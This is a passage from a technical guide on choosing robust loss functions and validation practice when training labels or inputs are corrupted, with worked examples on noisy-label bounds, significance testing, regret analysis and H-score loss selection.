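The final test needs trustworthy labels, and the 200 audited records are an obvious source if nobody has used them for training or tuning. But 200 records are enough to detect only large differences. Suppose two models disagree on 20 of them, and the first is right on 12 and the second on the other 8. The first model's accuracy is then 2 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 2.2 points. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would take about 4,000 records if the models disagreed at the same rate.

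### Tuning with noisy validation labels

Validation data used to choose settings and stopping times should be as corrupted as the data users will have in practice. *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) found that most of its methods did better when tuned on clean validation labels, so a study that tunes this way will tend to overstate what a user with only noisy labels can achieve.

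There is some theory in favour of noisy validation. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, assume that the noise depends only on the true class, that each class's correct label is still its most common one, and that some classifier is always right. They prove that this perfect classifier then also has the highest accuracy on the noisy labels. If another classifier falls short of that maximum by some amount, its clean error is at most

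(shortfall in noisy accuracy) / (smallest lead of a correct label over a wrong one).

If 10% of healthy patients and 30% of infected patients are mislabelled, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 80 percentage points in the healthy group and 40 in the infected group. A model whose accuracy on these noisy labels is 2 points below the maximum possible then has an error rate on the correct labels of at most 0.02/0.4, or 5%.

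The theorem concerns the best classifier and doesn't guarantee that imperfect ones are ranked correctly. Suppose a clerk marks 40% of the infected patients as healthy in the clinic with 900 healthy and 100 infected patients. The table compares three models.

| Model | Accuracy on true labels | Expected accuracy on recorded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 96.0% |
| Finds 80 infected patients, 30 false alarms | 95.0% | 92.6% |
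| Predicts "healthy" for everyone | 90.0% | 94.0% |

All the theorem's assumptions hold, but the useless model would score higher than the good one on noisy validation labels. Under uniform noise, this can't happen in a large enough sample, because accuracy has the same symmetry as MAE. But in the earlier case of ten classes and 40% noise, a 2-point lead on clean labels shrinks to 1.1 points on noisy ones.

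Sampling error adds to this. Chen and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 noisy validation records, a model's measured accuracy is at most 4.8 points too high, with 99% probability. Most of the differences between losses are smaller than this bound, which they call very tight. The bound applies to a single model chosen beforehand, and the same calculation for 20 models at once gives 6.2 points. These are worst-case limits, and the standard error for a model with 80% accuracy is only about 1.3 points.

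Experiments give mixed results on whether accuracy on noisy validation labels is a good guide to accuracy on clean ones. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) found that it was reliable on standard image sets, including under non-uniform and asymmetric noise. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) describes a failure on CIFAR images with 40% input-dependent noise in both the training and validation labels. A classifier trained with co-teaching, in which two networks choose examples for each other, scored 45.9% on the noisy validation labels and 69.9% on clean ones. Another classifier scored higher on the noisy labels but lower on the clean ones, so choosing between them by noisy validation accuracy would have selected the worse model.

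The kind of noise probably explains much of the disagreement. If the same misleading features cause errors in the training and validation labels, a model can raise its validation score by learning the errors. The review of earlier work in *crowd-hpo* (2025) describes a possible remedy, which is to estimate the noise and add more of it to the training labels but not the validation labels. This penalises models that copy the pattern of errors.

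With a clean test set, it is easy to measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a checkpoint on noisy validation data. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports three test accuracies for each method: the best during training, the average over the last few epochs, and the accuracy at the epoch with the highest noisy validation score. Only the third uses a checkpoint chosen without clean labels. A large gap between the first and third suggests that the problem is checkpoint selection, which a different loss may not fix.

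Bianco and colleagues found that corrupted inputs in the validation data can also spoil tuning. In a validation set of 200 records, a single record with a cross-entropy of 46 adds 0.23 to the average, which is enough to change which model looks best. The same record can change accuracy by only half a percentage point.

### What to report from the tests

Overall accuracy can hide a failure on a rare class, so the results should list accuracy for each class next to the majority baseline. They should also give the number of failed runs.

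A few successful runs are weak evidence that training is reliable. If a loss trains properly with three different random seeds, its failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. With five successful runs the limit is 45%, and lowering it to 10% takes 29 successful runs.

Running more seeds on one data set also can't show whether a result will hold on another. In 2006, Janez Demšar recommended comparing two classifiers across data sets with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which treats each data set as one observation. The test takes their difference in performance on each data set, ranks these differences by size, and adds up the ranks separately for the differences that favour each classifier.

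For example, in the RMEE study by Li and colleagues, RMEE beat C-Loss on eight of ten data sets when 40% of the inputs were replaced by outliers of variance 1,000. But two of the ten use the same balance-scale records and another two use the same iris flowers. Averaging each pair leaves eight observations. RMEE leads C-Loss on six of them, with rank totals of 29 and 7. If neither loss had a general advantage, a result at least this lopsided would occur 15% of the time. RMEE leads cross-entropy on seven of the eight, and the corresponding probability is 1.6%. These results are fairly good evidence that RMEE beats cross-entropy in this condition, but not that it beats C-Loss.

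For more than two losses, Demšar recommended the Friedman test, which compares their average ranks, before any comparison of pairs.

### Choosing by regret

A loss's regret in a condition is how far its accuracy falls below that of the best loss tested in that condition. The next table gives the regrets, in points of accuracy, for the two conditions in which cross-entropy and the bounded losses switched order in the accuracy ranking on the credit data.

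| Loss | 30% of the smaller class mislabelled | 40% of inputs replaced by extreme outliers | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0 | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Squared error | 2.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| C-Loss | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| QMEE | 1.9 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| RMEE | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

Someone who wants to limit the worst outcome would choose RMEE, whose largest regret is 1.1 points. Someone who wants the highest expected accuracy also needs the probability p of the second condition. Cross-entropy has the higher expected accuracy than RMEE if

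p × 17.2 < (1 − p) × 1.07,

which is true when p is below about 5.9%. Here p is the probability that the data set has this problem, whereas the 40% is the share of inputs that are bad if it does.

This calculation is useful even without an exact value for p. If every plausible value is well below 6%, or every one is well above it, the choice between the two is clear. If the plausible range includes 6%, it may be worth auditing more records.

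But these two conditions can't settle the choice, because they were picked for their contrast. Li and colleagues tested 19 conditions on the credit data, including the uncorrupted one, and cross-entropy beat RMEE in only one, the condition in the first column of the table. If the 30% of false labels had been in the larger class instead, RMEE would have led by 3.0 points, and cross-entropy would not be the better choice at any value of p.

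The break-even point also changes with the data set. In the same two conditions on the *setosa* data, cross-entropy leads RMEE by 3.3 points with wrong labels and trails it by 11.4 with wrong inputs, so the break-even probability is 22%. On the liver data, cross-entropy leads in both conditions, though by only 0.1 points with wrong inputs. The figure for the credit data is also uncertain. If the true gap in the first column were 0.5 points instead of 1.07, the break-even probability would be 2.8%, and if the gap were 1.6 points, it would be 8.5%.

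An audit would probably make the second condition irrelevant. If someone had replaced 40% of the inputs with extreme values, about 80 of 200 sampled records would be obviously wrong. After looking at the sample, the clinic or bank would know whether it had this problem, and p would be close to 0 or 1.

Regret also depends on which candidates are compared, and this comparison leaves out filtering. The credit data have 14 input variables, so a typical clean input lies about 4 units from the centre and a typical extreme outlier about 118. A filter should therefore catch nearly all of these outliers, which would leave about 276 clean training records. If cross-entropy trained on those records reached 84%, close to its 85.3% on uncorrupted data, RMEE's regret in the second condition would be about 6 points instead of 0. Li and colleagues didn't run this test, so the 84% is a guess.

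In a real decision, one would calculate the regrets over the whole list of conditions, using probabilities written down beforehand. One can drop any loss that does worse than another in every condition. One should average the scores over repeated runs before calculating the regrets, because otherwise the best score in each condition will partly reflect luck.

### Letting the data choose the loss

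A rule that picks the loss or its settings from the training data is an alternative to choosing them in advance. It is attractive when nobody knows how severe the corruption will be.

For the density power divergence, Warwick and Jones proposed such a rule in 2005. It estimates the mean squared error of the fitted parameters for each value of β as

(distance from a robust first estimate)² + estimated variance,

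and chooses the β with the lowest total. Small values of β usually have a low variance on clean data, but outliers pull their estimates away from the first one. The result depends on that first estimate, which may itself be wrong. The variance is also hard to estimate for a deep network, so people usually tune these losses on validation data instead.

Jewson and Rossell (2021), in *General Bayesian Loss Function Selection and the use of Improper Models*, address a more basic difficulty, which is that the usual methods for comparing models don't work for some losses. Minimising a loss is often equivalent to fitting a probability model whose density is proportional to e^(−loss). Squared error, for example, corresponds to a normal distribution. But if a regression loss levels off for large errors, e^(−loss) levels off above zero, so the area under the curve is infinite and it isn't a proper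 probability distribution, which those methods require.

Their criterion, the H-score, uses only the slope of the log density and the change in that slope, and neither depends on the total area. For a loss ℓ and an error r, one averages

ℓ′(r)² − 2ℓ″(r)

over the data, and a lower result is better.

Suppose nine errors have squares that average 1 and a tenth error is 100. With squared error, even the best scale gives an H-score of about −0.001, because the outlier makes that scale very large. A loss that behaves like r²/2 for ordinary errors and is flat at 100 scores about −0.9, since the outlier contributes nothing. Without the outlier, both losses would score about −1. The robust loss therefore has the better (lower) H-score when the data contain an outlier, and little advantage otherwise.

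Jewson and Rossell prove that, with enough data, the criterion selects the model closest to the process that generated the data, measured by the slopes of the log densities. They also use it to set a loss's adjustable parameters. Their examples are robust regression and density estimation. Class labels are discrete, so their log density has no slope and the formula can't be applied directly to a classifier's recorded labels. The process that generated the data also includes the corruption, so the criterion can detect a few unusually large errors but not a consistent set of false labels.

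It often makes sense to combine rules fitted to the data with choices made in advance. The rules can adapt to an unexpected level of corruption, and the advance choices can use knowledge that isn't in the records, such as a faulty meter's log. One can draw up a short list of losses from the audit and the regrets, then compare their validation accuracy, switching from the default only if another loss's lead is clearly larger than the sampling error of that lead.

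### How much weight to give the evidence

The strongest reason to choose a loss before testing it is a theorem whose assumptions have been checked on the data. For example, the guarantee for symmetric losses assumes uniform noise. In the clinic with equal classes, nine of the ten false labels belonged to infected patients. Uniform noise would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time, so the clinic shouldn't rely on the guarantee. Other assumptions are harder to check, such as whether training found the model with the lowest risk. A theorem with unchecked assumptions is a reason to test a loss, but not to choose it without testing.

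Results on held-out data sets with natural corruption come next. The errors in these data sets arose in ordinary use, and nobody used the data sets to design or tune the loss. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which contain human label errors, are a partial example, though Pellegrino and colleagues tuned their losses on both, so neither was held out in their study. Such evidence is scarcer for corrupted training inputs. Li and colleagues, Bianco and colleagues, and Jana and Ghosh all created the input errors they studied.

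Synthetic tests are weaker evidence about what will happen in practice, but they can show why something happens because the experimenter can change one thing at a time. They are most useful when the simulated errors resemble those found in an audit.

A single benchmark win deserves the least weight, especially if the researchers chose the settings by test accuracy. In the study by Majumdar and colleagues, the S-divergence loss led by two images on DermaMNIST, which is only a reason to try it on similar images.

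### When to keep the ordinary loss

Cross-entropy is a sensible default if the audit finds few errors of either kind and no robust loss clearly does better in the plausible conditions. It also makes sense when a filter removes the bad inputs, when the model is a simple classifier on good frozen features, or when a robust loss often fails to train. If people will use the predicted probabilities, cross-entropy has an advantage over GCE and MAE, which distort those probabilities even when the data are clean.

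Sometimes cross-entropy needs only a different cutoff, not a replacement. Blanchard and colleagues show that label noise doesn't change the order in which the best possible model ranks patients by risk, if the noise depends only on the true class and the two shares of false labels add up to less than 100%. Where the clerk marks 40% of infected patients as healthy, a flexible model trained with cross-entropy predicts 60% of each patient's true risk. A patient with a true risk of 50% gets a prediction of 30%, so lowering the cutoff from 50% to 30% restores the right decisions. The clinic needs an audit to estimate the 40%.
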